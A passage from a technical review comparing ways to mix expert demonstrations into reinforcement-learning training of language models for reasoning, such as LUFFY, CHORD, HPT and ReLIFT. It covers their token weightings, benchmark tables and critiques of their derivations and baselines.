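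Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the gradient becomes small at some step, which can happen at a poor solution. Suppose a model fails every attempt at a problem and gives the expert's tokens almost no probability. The failed rollouts all have the same advantage, so their contributions to the gradient cancel on average, and the expert's contribution is close to zero because the ratio is. The gradient nearly vanishes although the model has learned nothing. The gradient of a mixed objective can also be zero because the gradients of its two parts cancel, so the theorem, which Tan and Li restate, does not support their conclusion that their mixed objective reaches an optimum of both parts. They report no experiments.

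### Entropy collapse without shaping

The small ratio reverses SFT's emphasis on unlikely tokens, so expert tokens with low probability under the model get very small updates. As a result, training mostly reinforced expert tokens that were already likely, and entropy fell much faster than in ordinary RL. Scores rose quickly at first, then levelled off while RL without demonstrations caught up.

Yan and colleagues respond with a shaping function, which gives improbable expert tokens more weight. They measured each change by the average score on six mathematics benchmarks:

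| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| RL without expert solutions | 45.5 |
| Expert solutions, no shaping | 44.4 |
| Expert solutions with shaping | 47.8 |
| Expert solutions with shaping, no clipping of rollouts | 50.1 |

Adding DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the group gave slightly worse results than leaving them out until the shaping function was added. The joint mean determines when the expert solutions count, but the model still needs a usable gradient from their text. Without expert solutions, neither shaping (42.0) nor removing the clip (44.9) helped.

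### LUFFY's results

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems for 500 steps. The second column of scores below averages three tests outside mathematics. Other groups trained Oat-Zero and OpenReasoner-Zero from the same base model, using RL without demonstrations.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero | 43.7 | 45.2 |
| OpenReasoner-Zero | 41.0 | 51.6 |
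| RL only | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT only | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| RL plus an SFT loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Yan and colleagues report that LUFFY gains 6.4 points in mathematics and 6.2 in other subjects over earlier RL methods. For each figure, they compare LUFFY with the best outside model, and those models used different training data. Compared with their own RL run on the same problems, LUFFY gains 4.6 points in mathematics and 0.5 in other subjects. The expert solutions therefore helped in mathematics but made almost no difference elsewhere.

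The comparison with RL plus an SFT loss is more informative about the design because that run also used 7 rollouts and 1 expert solution per prompt. It scored 5.4 points below RL alone, and its responses grew even longer than the expert's. The same kind of demonstration that helped inside the group was harmful when used in a separate loss, which is consistent with CHORD's results with fixed weights.

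LUFFY beat SFT followed by RL by only 1.9 points in mathematics, and the 2026 replication found that the SFT baseline was faulty. However, LUFFY needed 59% as many GPU hours.

LUFFY still imitated DeepSeek-R1 a good deal. On a measure of textual similarity to DeepSeek-R1's answers, SFT scored 57.5, LUFFY 44.8 and RL alone 8.8. But LUFFY's answers were shorter than the SFT model's, averaging 2,832 tokens compared with 4,646.

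The most direct test of whether expert solutions help on prompts that otherwise provide no signal used Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model at mathematics. Yan and colleagues built an easy set of problems that DeepSeek-R1 solves within 2,000 tokens and a harder set with a limit of 4,000. On the harder set, training reward fell to zero under ordinary RL but kept rising under LUFFY. After training on the easy set, LUFFY averaged 13.2 on the six benchmarks, RL 9.6 and SFT 5.9. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 17.1, so although LUFFY made training possible, the model was still weak at mathematics.

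### How much weight guidance should get

LUFFY's weights follow from the advantage formula, and nothing shows that they are the best ones. Torres, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?*, try to derive the best weight. They average two gradients, giving weight $1-\lambda$ to the one from ordinary rollouts and $\lambda$ to the one from rollouts that the model writes with guidance in its prompt. Guidance changes which responses the model writes, so the second gradient is a biased estimate of GRPO's. The proposed weight is

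$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + R_{\max}^2\,\delta^2\,T}.$$

Here $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the ordinary gradient, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $T$ is the response length, and $\delta$ is the most that guidance changes the probability of any set of responses. If $\sigma_0^2$ and $R_{\max}$ are both 1 and the response is 1,000 tokens long, guidance gets a weight of 0.91 at $\delta=0.01$ and 0.09 at $\delta=0.1$.

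Useful guidance has to change the model's responses, but the formula gives guidance less weight the more it changes them. If guidance raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 90%, $\delta$ is at least 0.89, and the guidance gets almost no weight. The theory treats GRPO's gradient as the ideal, but on such a problem that gradient is close to zero. The formula also has no term for whether guidance leads to correct answers.

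The derivation has other problems. At $\delta=0$ the formula puts all the weight on guided rollouts, although averaging two independent and equally noisy gradients equally would halve the variance. Minimising the paper's bounds on squared bias plus variance gives half the stated weight. Torres and colleagues also use $T$ for both response length and the number of training steps, and their prediction that guidance should fade during training requires $T$ to mean training steps. They model LUFFY as adding the expert solution to the prompt, but LUFFY trains on the solution itself. They report matching or beating LUFFY and plain GRPO with 31% fewer GPU hours, which may be a reason to try a decaying weight despite these problems.

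### A target that needs no expert probabilities

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, avoid the missing denominator by dropping the importance ratio. Their method, CBPO, starts from RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, for which the best policy has a known formula. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. CBPO trains the model to match the logarithm of that result, by minimising

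$$\Big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\hat{Z}(x)}\Big)^2.$$

The rescaling factor $\hat{Z}(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses that the reference model generates before training, with 24 responses per prompt in the main experiments. The loss does not depend on which model generated $y$, so demonstrations, new rollouts and old rollouts can share one dataset.

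Suppose 6 of the 24 reference responses are correct, rewards are 1 or 0, and $\beta=1$. Then $\hat{Z}\approx1.43$, and the target probability is 1.9 times the reference probability for each correct response and 0.7 times for each wrong one. If all 24 fail, the target for a correct demonstration is still $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability, so it provides a training signal where GRPO provides none. But at $\beta=1$ this factor is only 2.7, and the reference probability may be tiny, so demonstrations need a much smaller $\beta$ to have much effect. The mismatch also remains in another form, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, because the mixture of stored responses still determines what the model trains on most.

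Qwen3-1.7B trained with CBPO beat the same model trained with SFT followed by DAPO on four mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem. Its average accuracy was 2.33 points higher, and the share of problems it solved at least once was 4.44 points higher. Removing the demonstrations from CBPO lowered these scores by 1.88 and 3.84 points, which is most of the lead.

The reported precision is hard to believe, because random sampling alone should produce larger differences between runs. Each model wrote 960 graded responses to the 30 problems in AIME 2025, so one correct response is worth 0.10 points. The standard deviations across five training seeds are 0.05 or 0.06 points, which means the number of correct responses differed by about one between separately trained models.

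### Rewriting expert solutions in the model's own actions

Expert solutions can also be too unlike the model's own attempts for any weighting to help. In *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that operates a computer from screenshots. Their expert, Agent S2, divides the work between a planner and other components, and some of its actions have no equivalent among the learner's. The learner gave 58% of the expert's tokens a probability below 0.2. Converting the expert's solutions to the learner's format reduced this to 32%.

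BEPA has the learner redo tasks the expert has solved, with a plan in its prompt that GPT-4o summarised from the expert's solution. The learner succeeded for 88 of 115 expert solutions, and in a sample of its new solutions, only 11% of tokens had a probability below 0.2. During RL, BEPA replaces one rollout with a stored success only if all 8 rollouts fail, and it leaves the plan out of the prompt. Whenever the learner succeeds unaided, BEPA replaces the stored solution with one of the new ones.

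| Training | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | All 369 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 5.7% | 22.9% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 5.3% | 23.6% |
| LUFFY | 65.4% | 2.2% | 24.1% |
| BEPA | 73.2% | 10.3% | 32.1% |

LUFFY improved on the tasks it trained on but did worse than the untrained model on held-out tasks. BEPA improved on both, although on the held-out tasks this meant about 25 successes in 241, compared with 14 for the untrained model. Both parts of BEPA contributed. Using only the rewritten solutions reached 27.3% overall, and using only the updated store reached 29.7%.

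### Teaching facts that the model has never seen

Rewriting works only if the model can reach the answer with some help. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) studies new facts, which a model cannot work out for itself. One of its documents lists Apple on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker APL. A model that has learned AAPL will give the wrong answer in every rollout.

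The Golden-GRPO algorithm adds a correct answer to 8 rollouts. If all the rollouts fail, the correct answer has an advantage of $8/9\approx0.89$ and each rollout has $-1/9\approx-0.11$. Under LUFFY's unshaped ratio, a correct token at probability 0.01 would be pushed up by only 0.009, while a token at probability 0.5 in a wrong rollout would be pushed down by 0.056. Training would then weaken the wrong answer without teaching the correct one. Golden-GRPO removes the ratio and multiplies the ordinary SFT gradient by the advantage, which raises the push on the correct token to 0.88. As in LUFFY, the added answer's influence fades automatically, because its advantage reaches zero when every rollout succeeds.

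Hou and colleagues also leave out the division by the standard deviation, arguing that it would shrink the advantage early in training. But with one correct answer among nine and rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.31, so dividing by it would raise the correct answer's advantage from 0.89 to 2.83.

They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on simple questions about the documents and then compared algorithms for the final stage. BLANK tests facts that are new to the model, and COUNTER tests altered facts that contradict what it has learned. The table gives average accuracy.

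| Final stage | BLANK | COUNTER |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.1% | 19.4% |
| GRPO | 1.8% | 14.2% |
| LUFFY | 20.4% | 29.6% |
| Golden-GRPO | 35.1% | 43.7% |

Vanishing gradients do not fully explain the gap to LUFFY, because its shaping function already increases the gradient on improbable tokens. The setting also favours large gradients on these tokens. When the task is to learn a name or a date, the improbable token is what the model has to learn, and the rest of the answer is in familiar language because the base model wrote it. In an expert's mathematical solution, many improbable tokens only reflect phrasing, and large gradients on all of them could bring back the disruption that SFT causes.

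## Weighting individual expert tokens

CHORD's global weight and LUFFY's group advantages each apply one number to a whole solution, so they can't distinguish expert tokens that carry an idea from those that only reflect phrasing. Both methods therefore add a weight for each expert token, based on the probability $p$ that the model currently gives it. These weights replace an importance ratio that developers can rarely calculate.

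### What a correct ratio would do

For a whole demonstration, the correct importance ratio is the model's probability of writing it divided by the expert's. Weighting by this ratio turns an average over the expert's responses into an average over the model's own:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big].$$

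This holds for any quantity $f$, provided that the expert could have written everything the model might write.

Suppose a model solves quadratics by the formula 60% of the time, by completing the square 10% of the time, and gets the rest wrong. The expert uses the formula for 20% of its solutions and completes the square for 80%. If we treat each method as a single response, dividing the model's probability by the expert's gives a weight of $0.6/0.2=3$ for the formula and $0.1/0.8=0.125$ for completing the square. Among 100 demonstrations, the 20 that use the formula then count as 60 and the other 80 count as 10, the same numbers we would expect among 100 of the model's own solutions. The weighted demonstrations still include none of the model's wrong answers, because the expert never writes them.

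The same weighting changes what SFT does. For an expert that is always correct and could write any correct solution, the weighted gradient is

$$\sum_{y\text{ correct}} \pi_\beta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\sum_{y\text{ correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of the model's success rate, which RL follows when the reward is 1 for a correct answer. A correct ratio would remove the mismatch by turning SFT into RL. It would also remove much of the reason for using demonstrations, because a solution the model would almost never write gets a weight close to zero.

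Developers can rarely calculate the ratio anyway, because even most datasets of model-written solutions don't include the expert's probabilities. When a dataset does include them, the two models may still split text into different tokens. An expert's probability for "quadratic" as one token has no direct counterpart in a model that splits the word into "quad" and "ratic".

Long responses add a numerical problem, because the ratio for a response is the product of its token ratios. If the model gives every token 0.9 times the expert's probability, the ratio for 1,000 tokens is about $2\times10^{-46}$. At 1.1 times, it is about $2\times10^{41}$. A few demonstrations would dominate training, and the rest would have almost no effect. GRPO avoids the product by using each token's ratio separately, but this corrects only for the choice of token and not for how unlikely the model was to reach the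 expert's prefix.

### Four multipliers compared

CHORD also tests LUFFY's shortcut of setting every expert probability to 1, which reduces the ratio to $p$. The resulting heuristic gives an expert token more weight when the model already assigns it a higher probability.

Any such rule amounts to a multiplier on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the SFT gradient for that token. In LUFFY, Yan and colleagues replace $p$ in the objective with $f(p)=p/(p+\gamma)$, where $\gamma=0.1$. Differentiating gives

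$$\nabla_\theta f(p) = \frac{\gamma}{(p+\gamma)^2}\,\nabla_\theta p = \frac{\gamma p}{(p+\gamma)^2}\,\nabla_\theta\log p.$$

This multiplier reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p=\gamma$. CHORD multiplies the SFT loss by $p(1-p)$, treated as a constant when computing the gradient, so its multiplier has the same maximum but reaches it at $p=0.5$.

| Method | Multiplier | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.99$ |
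|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio with denominator 1 | $p$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| LUFFY | $\gamma p/(p+\gamma)^2$ | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.139 | 0.083 |
| CHORD | $p(1-p)$ | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

Multipliers are only comparable within a row, since other settings scale the whole row up or down. SFT gives a token with probability 0.01 the same multiplier as one with probability 0.5. LUFFY gives the less likely token about 60% of the other's multiplier, CHORD 4% and the plain ratio 2%. The model therefore still learns from unfamiliar tokens under LUFFY, while CHORD and the plain ratio mostly preserve its existing behavior. Unlike LUFFY and CHORD, the plain ratio also gives its largest multiplier to tokens with probabilities near 1.

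A small multiplier slows learning but doesn't stop it. The slowdown can be calculated for a choice between two tokens, assuming very small training steps and nothing else affecting the probabilities. Raising the expert's token from 1% to 50% then takes about 6 times as long with LUFFY's multiplier as with SFT's, 19 times as long with the plain ratio and 21 times as long with CHORD's. In real training, the RL loss may lower the token's probability again during that time.

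Protecting old behaviour conflicts with teaching new behaviour when a token's weight depends only on its probability $p$ under the model, because $p$ does not indicate why the token is improbable. Suppose the model gives probability 0.01 both to the expert's habitual opening, "Okay, let me", and to the first symbol of a substitution that solves the problem. Both get the same weight, so a weight high enough to teach the substitution also teaches the opening.

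### What the weights do to entropy and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues compared entropy during RL alone with entropy when they added demonstrations, either weighted by the ratio or unweighted. Without the ratio, entropy rose sharply as unfamiliar tokens disrupted the model's existing patterns. With the ratio, entropy collapsed to well below its level in RL alone. They give the same explanation as for the collapse in LUFFY without shaping, that training mostly reinforced tokens that were already likely. CHORD's function multiplies the ratio by $1-p$, which cuts the weight of a token with probability 0.99 a hundredfold. With this function, entropy avoided both the early collapse and the large spikes.

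LUFFY's shaping also kept entropy from collapsing. Under RL alone, entropy was close to zero after about 200 steps, while with shaping it stayed higher throughout training. Higher entropy does not guarantee a better model, however, since unweighted demonstrations also raised it.

Yan and colleagues found that adding shaping to LUFFY raised its average across six benchmarks by 3.4 points. Most of the gain came from AIME, where scores rose from 19.4 to 27.4 for 2024 and from 17.7 to 21.7 for 2025. AMC and MATH-500 gained only about 2 points each. They also tried five values of $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.5, and accuracy was noticeably higher at 0.1 than at the others. The score at 0.1 matches the 50.1 in their main results, so they seem to have chosen $\gamma$ on the test benchmarks, which favours LUFFY in comparisons. They also argue that shaping reduces the variance of the weights, but their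 argument assumes that the weights average 1, which is true of a correct ratio but not of one whose denominator is set to 1.

CHORD's ablation compares several weights on expert tokens. For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used 16 rollouts per prompt and 400 training steps, so the scores differ from those in their main experiments.

| Weight on expert tokens | Tool use | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
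|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations (RL only) | 77.1 | 55.0 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 78.5 | 59.7 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| 1 for the 5% of tokens with highest entropy, 0 for the rest | 77.8 | 58.8 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| Proportional to entropy | 78.0 | 52.5 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| $p$, with clipping above 0.4 | 75.9 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Focal loss, $(1-p)$ raised to a power | 73.4 | 34.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Focal loss gives the most weight to improbable tokens, and it did far worse than using no demonstrations. Weighting unfamiliar text more heavily seems to harm instruction-tuned models like these.

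Training on only the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well as CHORD's weighting function, scoring 29.9 against 29.3 averaged over the three competitions. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was about the next token, regardless of how likely it considered the expert's token. An expert token with probability 0.01 can therefore get full weight if the model's probability was spread over many options, but it gets none if the model was almost certain of a different token. Demonstrations may do the least damage where the model has no strong preference for another token.

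The comparison has no row for unweighted SFT, so it doesn't separate the effect of the shape of CHORD's weighting function from the effect of its size. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, a global weight of 0.1 gives each expert token an effective weight of at most about 0.025. In CHORD's fixed-weight tests, an unweighted loss at 0.02 did little damage but didn't significantly improve on RL alone, so the small weights may explain the stability but probably not the accuracy.

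CHORD's token weights also helped with two models that SFT alone made worse. On tool use, SFT lowered the score of Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, a small model from another family, from 49.5 to 29.6. SFT followed by RL reached 52.1, RL alone 58.9 and CHORD 61.6. On AMC, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 33.1 to 22.5, while RL alone reached 39.1 and CHORD 41.9. The choice of expert made little difference. Llama scored 78.5 on tool use with demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1 and 78.3 with those from the stylistically closer Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as would be expected if the weights screen out most unfamiliar phrasing.

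In the CHORD experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LUFFY scored 9.7 points below CHORD with token weights on AMC, 1.6 below on AIME 2024 and 2.9 below on AIME 2025. This suggests that protective weights suit a model whose behavior is already established, but the two methods also differ in how they decide which demonstrations count, and CHORD's developers ran the comparison. LUFFY did help the same model in Yan and colleagues' own tests, raising its average on six benchmarks to 40.7, compared with 35.2 for RL alone and 29.0 for SFT.

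### Dynamic Fine-Tuning: the plain weight without RL

Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the plain weight $p$ to ordinary SFT, with no rollouts or rewards. Two later papers use it as a baseline. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, trained models on 10,000 demonstrations from the NuminaMath collection, and Gan and colleagues used 100,000 from the same collection. Both tested the models on competition problems from the MATH benchmark:

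| Model | Experiment | Untrained | SFT | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Miao and colleagues | 23.2 | 40.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Gan and colleagues | 46.5 | 60.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Miao and colleagues | 32.4 | 51.5 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gan and colleagues | 59.1 | 67.2 | 70.4 |

Dynamic Fine-Tuning beat SFT by 17 to 20 points in one paper, where the SFT baseline was weak, and by 3 to 4 points in the other. The second paper's larger dataset may have helped SFT narrow the gap, but the models' scores before fine-tuning also differ by more than 20 points between the papers, so the two groups must have tested them differently.

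These models already specialise in mathematics, so they suit a weight that strengthens tokens to which they assign higher probability. Llama-3.2-3B had much less mathematical ability to strengthen. Miao and colleagues measured its average score across six mathematics benchmarks as 0.9 before training, 1.5 after SFT and 2.6 after Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

### PEAR: known probabilities and a later test

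PEAR is an SFT method for developers who do know the expert's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues at the University of Illinois, a different group from CHORD's, introduced it in the paper that found stronger SFT models could end up weaker after RL. For the logic puzzles, they sampled about 100,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-8B, so they could calculate its probability for each token.

PEAR first divides the model's probability for each expert token by the expert's. It then combines these token ratios, which we can call $\Delta_t$, into a weight in one of three ways:

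- At sequence level, every token gets the product of all the ratios in the response.
- At token level, the token at position $t$ gets $\gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j>t}\Delta_j$, the product of the ratios that come after it. Here $T$ is the response length and $\gamma$, unrelated to LUFFY's, is a discount of at most 1.
- At block level, neighbouring tokens share a weight based on everything after their block.

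The weight then multiplies the SFT loss and counts as a constant in the gradient.

The sequence-level weight is the correct ratio. Because the puzzle solutions are all correct, without a limit this weight would estimate the gradient of the model's success rate, up to a per-prompt factor. SFT would then make the same kind of update as the RL stage that follows, using the expert's responses.

PEAR's token-level weight depends on the ratios of model to expert probability for the tokens after the current one, and ignores the current token's own ratio. Suppose only two tokens remain after the current one, and the expert gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 while the model gives them 0.3 and 0.2. With no discount, the current token's weight is $0.06/0.72\approx0.08$, because the model is much less likely than the expert to produce that continuation. If the model found the continuation as likely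 as the expert did, the weight would be 1, even for a current token at $p=0.01$. PEAR can therefore give a large weight to a token the model finds unlikely, whereas CHORD would give that token a weight of 0.0099.

The products still shrink toward zero over long responses. PEAR limits both the token ratios and the final weight to a fixed range, and a weight at the lower limit no longer reflects how plausible the solution is. At token level, the final token always has a weight of 1 and the early tokens have the longest products, so training may concentrate on the end of a solution. Using blocks barely shortens the product, although the paper presents them as a way to do so, because the weight for an early block still includes every token after it.

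To test PEAR, Zhang and colleagues varied only the SFT objective, ran the same RL afterwards, and compared the final scores. One alternative objective trained only on tokens above a probability threshold, a stricter version of the protective weights in CHORD and Dynamic Fine-Tuning. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it gave the best puzzle scores after SFT but the worst after RL, lower even than with ordinary SFT. Training mainly on tokens the model already favours can make its answers more reliable at first but leave RL fewer alternatives to explore.

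Across six models, PEAR and its variants consistently did better after RL than ordinary SFT. The largest gain on the logic puzzles was for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose single-attempt accuracy after RL was 38.3% with PEAR and 13.1% with ordinary SFT. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 35% of problems at least once in eight attempts with PEAR, compared with 5% with SFT. These are the largest improvements, so they aren't typical. The 5% score is also surprisingly low for a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so PEAR's advantage there may partly come from SFT having gone badly.

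The parameters of models trained with PEAR changed less during RL, which fits the idea that PEAR anticipates the RL update. The paper also reports that PEAR remained effective when the expert's probabilities were unavailable and substitute models were used to estimate them. The accuracy of the weights is then limited by how well the substitute estimates those probabilities.

### Thresholds and success rates

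GFT, whose derivation treats SFT as RL with an indicator reward, uses a threshold $\tau$ on a token's probability $p$ to decide which tokens to weaken. Gan and colleagues say it restrains tokens below $\tau$ and leaves the SFT gradient unchanged for the rest, which corresponds to a multiplier of $p$ below the threshold and 1 above it. Their printed formula, applied directly to a demonstration in the group, instead gives 1 below the threshold and $1/p$ above it. Under both versions, familiar tokens count for more relative to unfamiliar ones than they do under SFT.

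GFT also scores each demonstration against three solutions from a stronger model and four of the learner's own attempts, so its results don't isolate the effect of the token weight. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 70.5 on MATH with GFT, 66.0 with GRPO and 64.4 with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct scored lower with GFT (44.8) than with SFT (46.5).

RASFT multiplies three factors. The first is $p$, as in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The second compares the model before training with the current one, using the geometric mean of the token ratios:

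$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

This needs no expert probabilities, and the mean stops it from vanishing because a ratio of 0.9 at every token gives 0.9 at any response length. The factor starts at 1 and falls as the model adopts the solution, but never below a fixed limit. The third factor depends on the model's success rate. RASFT pools the demonstration with the model's own correct rollouts, lowers the demonstration's weight as more rollouts succeed, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

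Miao and colleagues describe this as strengthening the expert's guidance on hard problems. But when every rollout fails, the demonstration is the only response in the pool, so rescaling gives it a weight of 1 regardless of its original weight. RASFT therefore reduces imitation on easier problems without increasing it on the hardest, where $p$ still suppresses unfamiliar tokens.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, RASFT averaged 27.7 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 24.2 for Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Removing the model's own rollouts from the training data lowered RASFT's average to 25.1, so most of the gain came from those rollouts. With the 7-billion-parameter version, RASFT scored 32.3 and Dynamic Fine-Tuning scored 32.1.

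*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) drops token weights and keeps only the success rate. The model attempts each problem twice, and the SFT loss on the demonstration is weighted by the share of attempts that fail. The weight is therefore 1, 0.5 or 0, the same for every token in the demonstration, and training never uses the text of the attempts. If the model solves a problem half the time, there is a 25% chance that both attempts succeed and the demonstration gets zero weight on that pass. Lucky guesses have the same effect, which matters because all 10,000 training problems were multiple-choice.

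On MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 56.4 before training, 52.2 after SFT and 57.4 after the weighted version, so the weight mainly kept SFT from lowering the score. GRPO reached 59.4 with 8 rollouts per problem. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, SFT and the weighted version both scored 24.2, and GRPO scored 36.2. Wen and colleagues recommend the method when compute for rollouts is limited, and don't present it as a general replacement for RL.

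## Switching between supervised and reinforcement updates

Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning uses the model's success rate to scale a supervised loss. Other methods use the success rate to switch between supervised and reinforcement updates, training on the demonstration where the model fails and on its own rollouts where it succeeds. These methods need no weight $\mu$, but a developer must still choose what triggers the switch. Some methods switch for each prompt, while others switch for a whole training step.

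### HPT's gate

Hybrid Post-Training (HPT) is the method that Lv and colleagues propose alongside their unified gradient. It handles each prompt as follows:

1. The model writes 8 rollouts, and a rule checks their final answers.
2. The success rate $P$ is the number of correct rollouts divided by 8.
3. If $P$ is at or below a threshold $\gamma$, the prompt contributes the SFT loss on its demonstration.
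4. If $P$ is above $\gamma$, the prompt contributes the GRPO loss on its rollouts.

The threshold is 0 for Qwen models and 2/8 for Llama.

If $\gamma=0$ and the model solves an easy prompt in 6 of its 8 attempts, $P$ is 0.75, so HPT applies GRPO. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. HPT does not use the demonstration for this update, even if the demonstration contains a better method.

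When all 8 rollouts on a prompt fail, their rewards provide no learning signal for GRPO, so HPT trains on the demonstration instead. An expert token with probability 0.01 then gets the full SFT gradient of 0.99 on its logit. If one of the 8 rollouts succeeds the next time the prompt comes up, HPT switches that prompt to GRPO, and the successful rollout gets an advantage of +2.65.

With a threshold of 0, HPT sends only prompts with no successes to SFT, so it loses no RL signal. A threshold of 1/8 also sends prompts with one success to SFT, and GRPO reinforces a correct rollout most strongly on these prompts.

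HPT still adds the two gradients when a batch contains both prompts trained with SFT and prompts trained with RL. Giving each loss a coefficient of 1 also does not weight them equally. As printed, the RL loss sums over the tokens of each rollout, while the SFT loss averages over the tokens of the demonstration. A token in a 4,000-token demonstration would then have 1/500 of the weight of a rollout token, before multiplying by the advantage. The code may scale the losses differently.

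### HPT's results

Lv and colleagues tested three base models on six mathematics benchmarks. They also tested the largest Qwen model on two science benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and GPQA. The table gives average scores.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 29.6 | 15.6 | 4.6 |
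| SFT | 44.5 | 46.4 | 36.9 | 5.9 |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 58.8 | 34.0 | 9.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5 | 49.3 | – | – |
| LUFFY | 49.8 | 60.1 | 34.7 | 13.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 62.3 | 41.9 | 18.2 |

HPT had the highest average in every column. Its lead over SFT followed by GRPO is the least certain, because a 2026 replication found faults in two-stage baselines of this kind. The Llama scores for SFT, GRPO and LUFFY come from the LUFFY paper, so differences in set-up may explain some of HPT's lead on Llama.

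On the 7-billion-parameter model, much of HPT's lead over LUFFY came from AIME 2024, where HPT scored 33.0 and LUFFY scored 26.1. On AIME 2025 the two were nearly level, at 21.9 and 21.8. The MATH-500 results are inconsistent. The main scores of 89.2 and 88.4 put HPT ahead by 4 problems out of 500, but in a separate count HPT solved 43 problems that LUFFY missed and missed 16 that LUFFY solved, a lead of 27.

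In the threshold experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, HPT averaged 41.9 with $\gamma=0$, 38.7 with $\gamma=1/8$ and 39.0 with $\gamma=2/8$. More imitation did not help this model, which is consistent with a higher threshold discarding useful RL signal. Lv and colleagues chose $\gamma=2/8$ for the weaker Llama model but report no threshold comparison for it.

They also tested whether SFT is the right way to use the demonstrations the gate chooses. Replacing it with LUFFY's off-policy RL loss lowered the average from 41.9 to 38.1, and a mixture of the two losses reached 40.3. This agrees with Golden-GRPO's lead over LUFFY, since Golden-GRPO also uses the ordinary SFT gradient.

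The remaining experiment measured pass@1024, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. RL often raises accuracy on a single attempt without raising this figure, which some researchers take as a sign that the model learns nothing new from RL. Lv and colleagues generated 2,048 solutions for each problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. HPT had the best results overall at large numbers of attempts, although they had expected it to score between SFT and GRPO.

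This is weaker evidence of new ability than it looks. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would produce the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A model's wrong answers are not uniformly distributed, but more varied output is still an advantage on this measure, and HPT kept entropy higher than GRPO did.

### ReLIFT saves up the failures

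HPT uses a demonstration as soon as a prompt fails. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, instead collect failed prompts and train on them together. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with SFT and with RL on the same 8,000 problems and tracked accuracy on 1,000 others. RL did better on problems the original model solved at least 3 times in 8. SFT did better on problems the original model never solved, but it also made the model fail some problems it had solved before.

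Their method, ReLIFT, follows from this division of labour:

1. Run GRPO as usual, with 8 rollouts per prompt.
2. When all 8 fail, put the prompt and a correct demonstration in a buffer.
3. When the buffer holds enough examples for a batch, take one SFT step on them.
4. Return to GRPO.

The SFT step adds a small entropy bonus to keep imitation from making the model's output less varied. In the experiments, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the demonstrations in advance, although Ma and colleagues describe them as collected online. A developer could collect them online by requesting them from a stronger model while RL continues.

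ReLIFT used 8,640 demonstrations out of about 46,000 available. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro.

| Training | Demonstrations | GPU hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 46,000 | 64 | 49.0 |
| RL | 0 | 320 | 46.9 |
| SFT on all demonstrations, then RL | 46,000 | 456 | 50.7 |
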